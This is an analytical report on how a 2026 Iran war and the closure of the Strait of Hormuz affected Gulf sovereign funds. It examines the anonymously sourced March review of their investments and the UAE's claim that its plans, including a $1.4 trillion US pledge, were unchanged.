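# The UAE's March 2026 statement that its investment plans were unchanged, and the reported review of Gulf sovereign funds

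## Gulf sovereign funds, their overseas pledges and the Iran war

Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Qatar and Kuwait have the four largest economies in the Gulf, and all four keep much of their oil and gas wealth in state-owned investment funds. In 2025 Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar promised the United States investment and trade worth more than $3 trillion. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Iran struck back at the Gulf states as well, and closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which they export much of their oil and gas. On 11 March Reuters quoted an unnamed Gulf official as saying that three of the four states were reviewing their funds' investments (the March review). Reuters also carried a statement from the UAE's foreign ministry that the country's own investment plans had not changed.

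### How oil money becomes fund money

Sovereign wealth funds, or sovereign funds, have no universally accepted definition. *Sovereign Wealth Funds and Foreign Policy* (Roll, 2026) describes them as government-controlled investment vehicles that put state surpluses into securities and other assets to earn a return. Central banks also hold foreign assets, but mainly to steady the currency, and pension funds owe their money to particular contributors. Sovereign funds have neither duty, so their governments are fairly free to decide what the money is for.

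When oil and gas exports bring in more than the government spends, the surplus can go to the fund. Until the 1990s, according to Roll, the four governments put such surpluses mostly into safe bonds, especially US government bonds. Oil prices then rose steeply between 2002 and 2008, and by 2007 Gulf governments were saving around 40 percent of their income on average. They enlarged their funds, founded new ones and moved into companies, property and infrastructure. A fund can therefore finance new investments with new transfers from the state, earnings on its existing assets or borrowing. A war that stops exports reduces the transfers first.

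The table lists the best-known funds, with estimates of their size from MEED's *Beyond oil*, Zawya's *Sovereign giants PIF, ADIA, KIA thrive in trillion dollar club* and Bloomberg's *Blue Owl, xAI Bets Boost Qatar Fund's $500 Billion US Pledge* (2025).

| Fund | Owner | Estimated assets | Source of the estimate | How it mostly invests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA) | Abu Dhabi, UAE | $1.1 trillion | MEED | Abroad, as a rather passive investor |
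| Mubadala | Abu Dhabi, UAE | $330 billion | MEED | Active stakes in technology, health care and energy |
| Public Investment Fund (PIF) | Saudi Arabia | $941 billion or $1.15 trillion | MEED; Zawya | About 76 percent inside the kingdom in 2023 |
| Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) | Qatar | $524 billion | Bloomberg | Large stakes in Western companies, prestige property |
| Kuwait Investment Authority (KIA) | Kuwait | At least $1 trillion | Zawya | International portfolio, close to the classic model |

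Abu Dhabi, the UAE's most powerful emirate, has other investment vehicles. ADQ has focused on the countries around the UAE and agreed a $35 billion package with Egypt in 2024. L'imad, a newer holding company, is absorbing ADQ. MGX invests in technology, with a focus on AI.

The funds in the table total roughly $4 trillion, if Kuwait's fund is counted as exactly $1 trillion. Published totals differ considerably, mostly because they cover different funds. Roll gives about $3.5 trillion for five funds, including ADQ but excluding Kuwait's fund. Semafor, a news site, reported $5 trillion in April 2026 for the largest funds of the four states, using data from Global SWF, a consultancy that tracks sovereign funds. Arab Center Washington DC's *Protection or Vulnerability?* gives about $6 trillion, an estimated $2 trillion of it in the United States. It counts roughly 11 funds across all six members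 of the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC), which are the four states plus Bahrain and Oman.

Estimates of the UAE's state-owned assets vary widely with the institutions counted. Global SWF puts three Emirati funds at $1.97 trillion and seven state-owned institutions at nearly $2.5 trillion (Khaleej Times, *UAE's top 3 sovereign wealth fund assets set to jump*, 2026). Its widest measure, which also includes public pension funds and central banks, gives the UAE about $2.9 trillion (Ibrahim, 2026). Totals also depend on the date of the estimate, and much of the data is estimated by outsiders because the funds disclose little. The gap between the two PIF figures in the table is a fair guide to how precise such estimates are.

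### Pledges, commitments, deployment and holdings

News reports about Gulf money tend to conflate four things that differ in how hard they are to undo. Qatar's fund provides an example of each.

The head of QIA's American arm told Qatar News Agency that the fund intends to invest $500 billion in the United States over ten years (*Head of QIA Advisory USA to QNA*). This is a pledge, meaning a public promise of future investment, usually without a binding contract or a yearly schedule. If QIA invests only half that amount, no company can sue it for the rest. It would lose goodwill in Washington, though perhaps not right away, because a pledge without yearly targets can fall far behind before anyone can show it.

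In September 2025 QIA also committed about $1 billion to a data centre venture with the American investment firm Blue Owl Capital. A commitment is a sum that a fund has agreed by contract to invest. To leave such a contract, a fund normally has to renegotiate or break it, unless the contract has a force majeure clause, which excuses a party when an event such as war prevents it from performing. A fund probably could not use such a clause merely because its government had become short of money, though that would depend on the wording.

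QIA had by then joined a $13 billion funding round for Anthropic, the American AI company. Once a fund has paid for shares like these, the money counts as deployment, and the company does not owe it back. The fund can only look for a buyer. (Trackers usually count deals when the parties announce them, so deployment figures can run ahead of the cash.)

Selling assets a fund has held for years, such as QIA's large stake in Volkswagen, is divestment. A fund can sell listed shares quickly, though a large sale pushes down the price. An office block in London or a stake in a private company takes longer to sell, and a hurried seller has to accept less. Over the past 20 years the Gulf funds have moved further into property, infrastructure and private companies, and Arab Center Washington DC argues that they could not sell such holdings without relatively large losses.

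A fund that needs to save money therefore has good reason to start by cutting deals it has not yet signed. Those cuts are also the hardest for outsiders to see.

### The pledges to the United States

Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman of Saudi Arabia made the first of these pledges in January 2025, in a phone call congratulating Donald Trump on his return to the White House. The Saudi state news agency said he spoke of $600 billion in trade and investment over four years, "and potentially beyond that", but did not explain where the money would come from (Al-Monitor, *Saudi crown prince promises Trump $600bn trade, investment boost*, 2025).

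By May the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment* (2025) was presenting the whole sum as a commitment to invest in the United States. However, the deals it lists include Saudi purchases of American arms (nearly $142 billion), gas turbines ($14.2 billion) and Boeing aircraft ($4.8 billion). Another $80 billion is spending "in both countries" by a group of companies that includes Google, Oracle and Uber. In November 2025 the crown prince raised the total to almost $1 trillion, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Solidifies Economic and Defense Partnership* (2025), which gave no time frame for the new figure. By comparison, Saudi direct investment in the United States stood at $9.5 billion in 2023, excluding ordinary portfolios of shares and bonds.

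The UAE's pledge has the clearest time frame. In March 2025 the country promised a $1.4 trillion "investment framework" over ten years. The White House's *Thanks to President Trump, UAE Announces Significant Investments in U.S. Economy* (2025) gives a few examples, some much firmer than others. ADQ and an American partner announced a $25 billion initiative for energy infrastructure and data centres. MGX belongs to a partnership with BlackRock, Microsoft and others that "will seek to mobilize up to $100 billion", not all of which would be Emirati money. Two months later Trump announced over $200 billion of commercial deals in Abu Dhabi. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) says they build on the framework but does not make clear how much of the $200 billion counts towards the $1.4 trillion. The deals include a $14.5 billion order by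 Etihad, Abu Dhabi's airline, for Boeing aircraft.

Qatar's figure is the most loosely defined. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $1.2 Trillion Economic Commitment in Qatar* (2025) refers to an agreement to "generate an economic exchange worth at least $1.2 trillion", which can include almost anything the two countries buy from each other. The White House gave no period for this sum, which is about six times Qatar's annual output, according to Semafor's *Qatar commits more than $200 billion in US investment* (2025). Actual agreements came to $243.5 billion, including a $96 billion order by Qatar Airways for up to 210 Boeing jets. The $1.2 trillion includes QIA's $500 billion over ten years, according to Gulf Times' *Qatar eyes digitalisation, AI amid plans to double US investments* (2025).

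The White House's tally of these Gulf deals does not include Kuwait. Rachel Ziemba, who runs a political risk advisory firm, judged that at least some of the other countries' pledges "were more signals of intent". DW's *No more big spenders* (2026) reported her remark a week after the March review became public.

### The war from February to November 2026

The United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran responded with missile strikes on US bases in the Gulf. On 4 March it declared the Strait of Hormuz closed, and tanker traffic fell almost to nothing. Before the war, about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade and a fifth of its liquefied natural gas went through the strait. Iran also attacked airports and oil facilities in the Gulf states. Its strikes stopped production at an Emirati aluminium smelter that Mubadala partly owns, and hit three Amazon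 data centres.

The United States and Iran agreed a two-week ceasefire on 7 April (8 April in Iran), but it did not reopen the Strait of Hormuz for long. The US Navy began to blockade Iranian ports on 13 April, after peace talks failed, and Iran kept up its own restrictions on shipping. On 17 June the two presidents signed a memorandum to end the war, but the truce broke down on 8 July after Iranian attacks on merchant ships. Yemen's Houthis, allies of Iran, joined in that month. Saul, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Hormuz traffic slows further after US threatens more economic pressure on Iran* that traffic through the strait was again close to a standstill by 14 August.

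Gulf oil exports recovered in the autumn, well before shipping did. On 13 November Schuler (2026), in *Gulf Oil Exports Recover as Hormuz Shipping Struggles*, reported that Gulf exports, excluding Oman's, had reached 18.4 million barrels a day in October, 26 percent below the pre-war level, while the number of ships passing through Hormuz was still about 65 percent down. The latest weekly count at the time included seven attacks on tankers. Iran's foreign minister then went to Oman for talks on safe passage (Al-Monitor, *Oman, Iran discuss safeguarding maritime corridors, as attacks in Hormuz increase*, 2026). On 19 November Hilotin (2026), in *Iran, Oman move closer to Hormuz shipping 'deal'*, reported that Tehran had confirmed a temporary arrangement.

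At the end of March, the UN Development Programme estimated that the war could cost Arab economies $120 billion to $194 billion. The six GCC states could account for $103 billion to $168 billion of that, or 5.2 to 8.5 percent of their output. UNDP's *Hard-won development gains could be wiped out* (2026) describes these figures as "illustrative estimates" from a model of a four-week conflict rather than measured losses. Arab Center Washington DC links the March review to losses of "almost $200 billion", but that is the top of the range for the whole Arab region and exceeds even the UN's highest estimate for the Gulf.

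The fighting lasted months longer than the model assumed. Rahmati (2026), in *ESCWA*, reported in September that a second UN body, the commission for Western Asia (ESCWA), put the first month's cost to Arab economies at nearly $150 billion. In November the credit insurer Allianz Trade estimated physical damage in the Gulf at just over $200 billion and the total economic cost by 2030 at $790 billion, according to The Brussels Times' *US-Iran war has caused over $200 billion in damage in the Gulf* (2026). Allianz Trade's damage figure is not an update of the UN's, because physical damage and lost output are different quantities.

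### Why higher oil prices did not protect state income

Gulf governments have lived through many falls in the oil price. When the price falls, they can still sell their oil, though at a lower price, and their ports and refineries are undamaged. In 2026 they had difficulty exporting oil even as the price rose, with crude passing $100 a barrel on 8 March.

Suppose a state normally exports 100 barrels at $70 and earns $7,000. The price rises to $110, but only 30 barrels can leave. Income drops to $3,300. With exports at full volume, the price would have to fall to $33 to do the same harm. (The numbers are invented; the multiplication is the point.)

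Part of that loss is only a delay, because stored oil can be sold later. But producers that cannot send their oil and gas by another route have to shut down production once storage is full, according to *Iran war set to push GCC economies into recession* (Oxford Economics, 2026). Oxford Economics cut its forecasts for Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and the UAE heavily for this reason, and those for Saudi Arabia and Oman by less. DW, also drawing on Oxford Economics, had earlier listed Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar, but not the UAE, as the states without alternative routes, so the UAE's exposure was less clear-cut than that of Qatar or Kuwait.

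Growth forecasts for the Gulf worsened quickly. In mid-March Oxford Economics still expected the GCC economies to grow by 2.6 percent in 2026, but by 30 March it expected them to shrink by 0.2 percent. In April the World Bank forecast growth of 1.3 percent, with contractions of more than 5 percent in Kuwait and Qatar. By October it also expected the Gulf economies to shrink, which Euronews discusses in *Why higher oil prices are not saving Gulf economies* (2026).

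The effect on the sovereign funds depended largely on how long the closure lasted. Semafor argued in April that if trade returned to normal after a few months, the Gulf states would soon have large surpluses to invest again. A long closure would mean months without new surpluses while governments paid for air defence and repairs, and perhaps drew on the funds to cover their budgets.

By the autumn, the outcome was somewhere in between. Crude exports in October were about 82 percent of their pre-war volume, so a price 22 percent above the pre-war one would bring in the same revenue, leaving aside freight and insurance. That was within reach for the region as a whole, with crude still at around $93 in mid-November after a peak of $136. But exports of refined products and liquefied petroleum gas were still roughly half their pre-war level, and a recovery in one country's crude exports does not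 raise revenue for a neighbour that cannot ship its own.

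## What an unnamed Gulf official told the Financial Times and Reuters

Reports that Gulf governments were rethinking their funds' investments began on Thursday 5 March, less than a week into the war, when the Financial Times (FT) quoted an unnamed official. Reuters published an interview with an unnamed official six days later, and the UAE's foreign ministry told Reuters for that story that its investment plans were unchanged. The two accounts overlap heavily but differ on points that matter for the UAE's statement.

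### The two accounts compared

The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reproduced much of the FT's text in *Gulf countries reviewing US investments amid Iran war* (2026). Mills, Uppal and Maccioni wrote the Reuters report.

| | Financial Times, 5 March | Reuters, 11 March |
|---|---|---|
| Who spoke | A "Gulf official", and separately an adviser to a Gulf government | A "Gulf official" who wanted anonymity because the matter was sensitive |
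| How many states | Three of the big four had discussed the strain; "a number of Gulf countries" had begun reviews | Three of the big four were reviewing |
| Which states | The official declined to say | The official did not say |
| What the review could affect | Pledges to foreign states or companies, sports sponsorships, business contracts, sales of holdings | Pledge reversals, divestments, sponsorship deals |
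| Force majeure | States were checking whether they could invoke it | No mention |
| Contact between the states | Joint discussion of the strain | Talks between governments, but no coordination of the assessments |
| Condition | "Especially if the war and related expenses continue at the same pace" | "if this lasts long" |

The accounts differ most on the number of states. The FT's official said three governments had talked to each other about their budgets, but described those reviewing their investments only as "a number of Gulf countries", which could mean two and could include Bahrain or Oman. The Reuters official said three of the four largest economies were reviewing their investments.

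The FT reported that the states discussed the strain jointly, while Reuters reported that their assessments were not coordinated. Both reports can be true, since ministers could easily have discussed lost revenue together and then conducted separate reviews. The Reuters official said that senior government representatives held the talks and that the funds did not take part, and the FT's official called the review "internal".

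Force majeure appears only in the FT's account. It applies only to signed commitments, not to pledges without a contract. The governments may have lost interest in the clauses by 11 March, or Reuters and its source may not have discussed them. QatarEnergy, the state gas company, declared force majeure to its customers in the same week after a drone attack stopped production, but this is separate from a fund's investment contracts.

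The reports are less clear about how far along the review was. The FT's official called it a precautionary measure, prompted by lower income from energy, tourism and aviation and higher spending on defence. The Reuters official said that the states "are all assessing" their investments "if this lasts long", which describes the assessment as both under way and conditional on a long war. The same official said that a review of fund strategies "has already started", but also that governments would look at the balance sheet "once the war is over" and then work out how to cover the losses. The most natural reading is that governments had started looking at their options in March, and that any decision to cut depended on how long the war went on.

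### One official or two

It is not known whether the FT and Reuters quoted the same official, and neither outlet said whether its official had also spoken to the other. When the FT's story came out, Reuters covered it in *Gulf states could review investments due to financial strains*, noting that it could not verify the report and that the FT had not given the official's name or position. By 11 March, Reuters had an official to quote. This may have been a second official who confirmed the story, or the same one speaking to both outlets. The Reuters official's phrase "three of the big four" is very close to the FT's wording, though anyone who follows Gulf economies might count them that way.

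The evidence of a common source is stronger for the FT's report and one by CNN, which Telegrafi's *Trouble for Trump* carried in translation. The translation garbles whom the official was speaking to, but it was probably CNN. Like the FT's official, CNN's described an internal review of force majeure clauses by "a number" of countries, and listed the same causes in the same order. Both reports seem to draw on one official or one prepared text. CNN said it could not confirm which countries were involved.

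An official who speaks to three newsrooms is still only one source. A second official speaking independently would provide some check on the first one's account.

An official in a Gulf government is well placed to know what that government is doing, but has to learn about the others from meetings or hearsay, especially if the assessments were not coordinated. The claim that at least one government had begun a review is therefore fairly believable. One would also expect a review from any finance ministry whose country's main export had just stopped. The claim that three governments had begun reviews is less reliable. The official described pledge reversals and divestments as possibilities, and no one claimed that a government had chosen any of them.

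### What the governments replied

Reuters sought comment in all four states, but only the UAE answered on the record. Its foreign ministry said the country's economic strategies strengthened its "capacity to absorb any geopolitical and economic pressures" and that there was "no change to investment plans or long-term economic priorities".

Saudi Arabia's finance ministry was not immediately available for comment. A Saudi source whom Reuters did not name said that PIF was instrumental to the kingdom's economic transformation and that no one should expect it to revise its long-term investment plans because of the geopolitical situation. The official who described the review was also unnamed, so anonymity is not a reason to discount one account more than the other.

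Qatar's finance ministry did not respond, and Reuters could not reach the Kuwaiti ministry responsible for the economy and investment for comment. This does not establish that either state was among the three, since ministries fail to answer reporters for many reasons and both countries were in the second week of a war.

### Why the three must include Saudi Arabia or the UAE

If the official was right that three of the four states (Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar and Kuwait) were reviewing their investments, only one was not. Saudi Arabia and the UAE had both given Reuters assurances, so at least one of them was reviewing its investments when it did so.

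The UAE belongs to three of the four possible groups of three, but its chance of being included can't be put at 75 percent, because nothing suggests that the groups are equally likely. Qatar and Kuwait had the most obvious reason for a review, since neither had another export route when Hormuz closed. If both were among the three, the third was either Saudi Arabia or the UAE. Saudi Arabia was already struggling with budget deficits before the war, so it may have been the third, but this is a guess. The Reuters report does not establish whether the UAE was one of the three.

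These accounts could all be true, because a government can review its plans without changing them. The UAE's ministry denied any current change to its plans, but it did not deny a review or say that the official must have meant other countries. The Saudi source's assurance likewise concerned revisions to long-term plans, which leaves room for a review and for short-term cuts.

On 22 June, Abu Dhabi's Investment Affairs Council, under Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, openly reviewed first-quarter earnings, recent deals and projects due later in the year. The Circuit's *Abu Dhabi assesses plans for sovereign funds in turbulent year* (2026) lists ADIA, Mubadala, L'imad and the national oil company among the institutions under review. This is weak evidence about March, because a council that studies quarterly earnings presumably does so in peacetime too. But it shows that a "review" can be routine,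 and that officials can assess plans without first deciding to change them.

The official's account and the ministry's would conflict if the UAE had already decided by 11 March to cancel or cut something, or if the ministry meant to deny that any review was going on. The first does not fit the official's own timetable, in which governments would work out how to cover their losses after the war. The second is possible, but the ministry could have denied a review in a few words.

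### How later coverage changed the claim

Many outlets retold the FT's report within days, and several named four states, although the FT had referred to three without naming them. IBTimes UK wrote that Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar and Kuwait had all begun an internal review of their agreements with Washington. A few paragraphs later it quoted the official's claim that three of the four had discussed the strain. The Deep Dive's *Caught in a War They Didn’t Choose* also reported that all four states were reviewing contracts, which it described as being "with the US".

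Telegrafi's headline made a different error by naming Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Qatar as the states reviewing their investments, although the article said that the official had declined to name any. Those are the three states that made large pledges to Trump in 2025, and someone seems to have assumed that they were also the ones conducting reviews. That would exclude Kuwait, though the official gave no reason to do so.

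The Reuters version changed less in retelling. The Circuit's *Gulf states review sovereign wealth funds amid Iran conflict* reported that "at least three" states were "formally" conducting reviews. The official had said three and had not described any formal procedure.

A more common change was to make the story about the United States alone. Dawn put a headline about US investments above an article about pledges to "foreign states or companies". DW reported on 18 March that three states were reviewing proposed investments in the US. Other outlets also described the review as something closer to a plan to withdraw. Samaa TV reported that three economies were weighing the withdrawal of investment from the United States, and The Siasat Daily ran the headline *Gulf states weigh pulling investments from US, as war impacts budget*. The FT's official had not limited the review to one country, and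 the Reuters official said outright that it covered global holdings. The narrowing is still understandable, since the FT itself discussed the American pledges and what a pullback might mean for Trump.

Reuters illustrated this much wider range with the UAE's agreement to invest up to $50 billion in Canada and a $30 billion development on Egypt's Mediterranean coast by Qatari Diar, which QIA backs. It also listed Qatar Airways' sponsorship of Formula 1 through 2027, Mubadala's sponsorship of professional tennis and PIF's partnership with the 2026 football World Cup. The official did not say that any of these deals was in doubt.

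The narrower version also affected what experts commented on. Tim Callen, a visiting fellow at the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington, told DW that he did not think such a review was likely. He said Saudi Arabia would probably want to spend more on defence, which would fit its promise to spend and invest more in the United States. That is a good argument against a Saudi retreat from the American pledge, but it has little bearing on whether Riyadh was also reviewing football sponsorships or property in Europe.

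Some outlets kept the uncertainty in their coverage. The New Arab's *US-Israel war on Iran could force Gulf states to review overseas investments* (2026) referred to three unnamed states and said it was unclear which investments, if any, would be affected. Newsquawk's *UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs says there is no change*, a one-line alert for financial traders, gave the UAE's assurance first, then mentioned reviews by "some Gulf states".

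Neither the FT's official nor the Reuters official said that the UAE was reviewing anything. But someone who had read that all four states were conducting reviews, or that the UAE was one of three doing so, would naturally take the ministry's statement as a denial of that report, and perhaps a false one.

### A possible message to Washington

Commentators quickly suspected that the official wanted Washington to hear about the review. On 6 March, investingLive (2026), a financial news site, wrote that someone had probably floated the story to get Trump's attention and make the United States either subsidise the Gulf's defence or seek peace. It also questioned whether the budget squeeze was real, since oil prices were rising and the blockage of Qatar's gas "should only be temporary". That objection now looks weak because the disruption in Hormuz lasted for months. The site also suggested that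 Iran might have asked for the leaks, but gave no evidence.

Reuters' *Gulf states can make a financial point to Trump*, a commentary that followed the agency's report, argued that the review was mainly meant to offset losses, but that governments could also use it to show their irritation. They had reason to be irritated, since some of them had advised Trump against attacking Iran, and Iran had then attacked them. Their leaders were unlikely to complain in public, given their close relations with Trump.

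The commentary then considered which investments the Gulf states could withdraw. Three of them had put a combined $24 billion into Paramount Skydance's bid for Warner Bros Discovery, a bid backed by Trump's allies in the Ellison family. PIF was putting $30 billion into the purchase of the video game company Electronic Arts. Pulling out of either deal would be a pointed snub, but deals that are nearly done are very hard to leave. The 2025 pledges would be easier to abandon, because only a minority had come with specific contracts. But Abu Dhabi relied on American chips, so withdrawing from American AI might still hurt the UAE more than the United States.

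Arab Center Washington DC doubts that the Gulf states have much financial leverage. It argues that a withdrawal would hurt their own funds more than the American economy, and notes that they hold only about 2 to 3 percent of US Treasury securities, against Japan's 13 percent. This is a strong argument against carrying out a threat, but a weaker one against hinting at it, because a hint carries very little risk when the official is anonymous and every government can still reassure its partners. On 17 March Majed al-Ansari, the spokesman for Qatar's foreign ministry, came close to making the same hint publicly when he warned that if the region imploded and began "pulling investments", households in almost every economy would feel it.

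If the official wanted to be heard in Washington, they would have had a reason to make the review sound larger or further advanced than it was, which is a reason to be careful with the figure of three and the talk of divestments. That motive would not mean that the official invented the review.

The evidence that the White House took notice is secondhand. The adviser quoted by the FT said the prospect of a review had caught its attention, but an adviser to a Gulf government had an interest in saying so. Later in March, a former administration official told Politico that Gulf states had warned they were "a couple weeks away" from having to bring home tens of billions of dollars from the United States, according to Raw Story's *Trump admin 'freaked out' as Iran war threatens to pull plug*. The official said this had "really freaked people out". This was a different and much more urgent claim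 than the one in the earlier reports, since it involved a forced withdrawal with a rough deadline. Arab Center Washington DC, writing after the ceasefire of 7 April, found no sign of a rapid sell-off. Either the warning was exaggerated or the governments found the money elsewhere, for instance by borrowing.

The White House was still publicly looking to the Gulf for money. Reuters' *Trump interested in calling on Arab states to help pay* (2026) reported that press secretary Karoline Leavitt said on 30 March that Trump would be interested in calling on Arab countries to help pay for the war.

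## The UAE: no change to investment plans

In two sentences quoted by Reuters, the UAE's foreign ministry said that the country had "forward-looking economic strategies" for absorbing shocks and that, "in this regard", its investment plans and long-term economic priorities had not changed. It did not name any country, fund, deal or sum, or mention the $1.4 trillion that the UAE had promised to the United States. Its words could apply to a share purchase in New York or a power station at home, so it is hard to say what would count as a change.

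The ministry was also describing the position on one day in March. It did not say what would happen if the war lasted, the condition the unnamed Gulf official had attached to the review. A fund could also slow its spending and still truthfully say that its plans were unchanged. Jahangir Aka, founder of the London firm Aka & Associates, told Mills and colleagues that Gulf investors would probably not start by selling foreign assets. He thought they might make new commitments more slowly and "defer sending money overseas" until the war's lasting effects were clearer.

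### Why the foreign ministry answered

Reuters approached the finance ministries in Saudi Arabia and Qatar. The UAE is a federation, and its big funds belong to individual emirates, mainly Abu Dhabi, rather than to the federal government. According to Gulf House, emirate governments have broad discretion over their funds, and one of the main ways they use the profits is to finance their own budgets. A federal finance minister would therefore not have been an obvious person to ask.

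The foreign ministry does not run the funds either, but it deals with the governments that expect their money. It has a special envoy for business, and in April it publicised a sovereign investment partnership with Britain that had reached nearly £30 billion, three times the original target (UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *UAE–UK Economic Partnership Deepens as Investor Confidence Holds Amid Regional Disruption*, 2026). According to the business publication EnterpriseAM (2026), every Emirati fund has a part in the country's wider strategy, including its foreign policy. The unnamed official had also told Reuters that governments, not the funds, were holding the talks.

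The ministry most likely wanted to reassure those foreign partners. Its statement could still be true, but a statement from ADIA or Mubadala would have been better evidence of what the funds were about to do.

### Later assurances, March to November

Emirati officials soon became more specific, mostly about the United States. On 19 March, Combs (2026) reported in *UAE to stand by $1.4 trillion US investment pledge* that Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, had written to the US-UAE Business Council. His letter said the $1.4 trillion framework would "stay on track with plans to accelerate deployment and funding", and that deals in AI, energy, manufacturing and infrastructure were on the way. His promise to speed up investment went further than the foreign ministry's statement eight days earlier.

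In *The UAE Stands Up to Iran*, published in The Wall Street Journal on 25 March, Al Otaiba (2026) wrote, "Our $1.4 trillion commitment is firm." Most of the article is about the war. He argued that a simple ceasefire would not be enough, offered Emirati help in reopening the Strait of Hormuz and said the UAE was not asking the United States to carry the full burden. American Defense International, a firm working for the embassy, distributed the article and filed a copy with the US Justice Department the same day. The investment pledge was part of the case for standing by the UAE, so Al Otaiba had good reason to make it sound solid.

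On a visit to Washington in April, Reem Al Hashimy, the minister of state for international cooperation, said the UAE had already invested about a trillion dollars in the American economy. She said it had committed to "another USD 1.4 trillion over 10 years", according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

On 6 May, Investment Minister Mohamed Alsuwaidi was more cautious than Al Otaiba, who had promised in March that spending would accelerate. Alsuwaidi told AFP (2026) that the sovereign funds "continue to deploy that capital actively at home and abroad", and described their approach as "steady, disciplined deployment". In the same week Sultan Al Jaber, the industry minister and head of the national oil company ADNOC, told a conference that investing at home was "a priority". The two ministers' statements are compatible, but money the funds invest at home is not available to invest abroad.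 The UAE had also left OPEC, the oil producers' group, so that it could pump more oil and invest the income in other industries.

By November the UAE's tone was confident. *UAE has come out of the war 'exceptionally well', investment minister says* (Rahman, 2026) reported on 12 November that the country was creating new opportunities to attract third-party capital, or money from other investors. This is weak evidence about whether the UAE is keeping its pledge to invest abroad, because a country can attract money and still fall behind on such a pledge.

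All of these speakers had a duty to sound confident. But they repeated the $1.4 trillion figure so prominently in March and April that abandoning it would now be more embarrassing, which is a small reason to take it seriously.

### What $1.4 trillion would require

Spread evenly over ten years, the UAE's pledge to invest in the United States comes to $140 billion a year. That is more than the seven largest and most active Gulf funds together invested worldwide in 2025. Global SWF (2026) put their total for that year at $119 billion, up 43 percent from 2024.

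Four of the seven funds are Emirati: ADIA, Mubadala, ADQ and the Investment Corporation of Dubai. Saudi Arabia's PIF accounted for $36.2 billion of the total, which leaves $82.8 billion for the other six. The four Emirati funds therefore invested at most $82.8 billion, and only if the Kuwaiti and Qatari funds invested nothing. The count excludes some Emirati money because ADNOC and the AI investor MGX are not among the seven, but those two would have to invest enormous sums to close the gap.

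Spending in the early months of the war was no closer to the pace the pledge requires. The five biggest Gulf spenders, three of them from Abu Dhabi, spent almost $26 billion in March, April and May, according to Fortune (2026). To meet the pledge, the UAE alone would have to invest $35 billion a quarter in the United States.

This arithmetic assumes that the whole $1.4 trillion is new money, but descriptions of the figure differ. Al Hashimy said "another" $1.4 trillion, and the White House in 2025 described the framework as an increase on the UAE's existing investments. The Circuit's *UAE expands U.S. investments amid disruptions from Iran war* (2026) described the figure as covering "planned and existing investments". The difference is large because the UAE says it already has about $1 trillion invested in the United States.

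| What counts towards the $1.4 trillion | New money needed | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Only new investment | $1.4 trillion | $140 billion |
| New investment plus the $1 trillion already there | About $400 billion | About $40 billion |
| New investment plus future gains on the $1 trillion already there, at 7 percent a year | About $430 billion | About $43 billion |

The top row better fits both Al Hashimy's wording and the White House's. The bottom row is speculative, and no official quoted here has proposed counting that way. It is included because $1 trillion left to grow at 7 percent a year nearly doubles in ten years, so counting that growth could cover most of the target with little new money from the UAE. At 9 percent, growth alone would come to almost $1.4 trillion.

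The pledge may also include things other than fund investments. Al Otaiba's letter called it an "investment and economic framework", which could cover trade, such as Etihad's order for Boeing aircraft. The White House listed five items when it announced the framework, but only three had a dollar figure: MGX's AI infrastructure partnership, ADQ's energy and data centre initiative and a $1.2 billion mining partnership. Even including the partners' money, these three come to at most $126.2 billion, or 9 percent of the pledge.

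The remaining items were a stake in a Texas gas export project and a plan by Emirates Global Aluminium (EGA) to build an American smelter. Only the smelter appeared to be fully new, according to Reuters' *UAE commits to $1.4tn US investment, White House says*. ADNOC had announced the gas project the year before, when Joe Biden was president. The White House did not explain how the UAE would get from these deals to $1.4 trillion.

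The UAE might be able to afford the largest version, $140 billion, but the figure looks more like an ambition than a spending plan. It is about 7 percent of the country's sovereign assets, which total more than $2 trillion. Mubadala has reported average returns of more than 10 percent a year over both five and ten years, according to Khaleej Times' *Mubadala assets hit $385b as UAE sovereign funds boost global clout* (2026). If the other funds did as well, their profits could in principle cover the $140 billion, but nearly everything they earned would have to go to one country, leaving little for emirate budgets, Canada, Egypt or projects at home.

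The claim that plans are "unchanged" is hard to test because neither government has published a yearly schedule. Suppose Emirati investors put $50 billion into the United States in 2026. This would be well above the average in the table's middle row but barely a third of the average in the top row. An official could still say that the plan had always been to spend more in later years, and nobody could prove otherwise. Outsiders can check individual deals, but only a handful have names and sums attached.

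### Signs of strength and strain

The UAE entered the war with a great deal of money. In April, Al Otaiba listed more than $2 trillion in sovereign investments, more than $300 billion in foreign currency at the central bank and about $1.5 trillion in bank deposits. The country could also keep exporting some of its oil through a pipeline to the coast beyond the Strait of Hormuz. In March, investors were still willing to lend to the UAE at low interest rates.

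Abu Dhabi investors also kept making deals. Arab Center Washington DC lists several from the first weeks of the war. ADIA invested in Dignari Capital Partners, which lends to companies in Asia, and announced a property venture with the investment firm Ardian. Mubadala bought a stake in Whoop, which makes wearable health devices. At the end of March, a unit of International Holding Company, an Abu Dhabi group chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, agreed to pay about $2.25 billion in an American energy deal.

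Funds negotiate such deals for months, so the ones they announced in March mostly reflect decisions from before the war. The deals are good evidence that the funds were not panicking, but they are little help in judging how much the funds would invest a year later, or in judging the American pledge in particular. ADIA invested $3.32 billion in emerging markets and $1.58 billion in developed ones between the start of the war and 1 June, according to Global SWF figures in The National (2026).

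The signs of strain were mostly domestic. In the first week of March, JPMorgan analysts cut their non-oil growth forecasts by 1.2 percentage points for the GCC and by 2.3 points for the UAE, the steepest cut in the group. The UAE probably fared worst because it had diversified so much. The war immediately disrupted aviation, tourism, ports and logistics, and the analysts warned that some of this damage would outlast any recovery in oil and gas.

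EGA, which planned to build the American aluminium smelter, also owns the one at Al Taweelah that Iran's strikes had shut down. The attack did not necessarily delay the American project, but it deprived EGA of income that could have helped pay for it. The authorities also had new demands on their money, including a support package for banks and a $272 million relief fund for businesses in Dubai.

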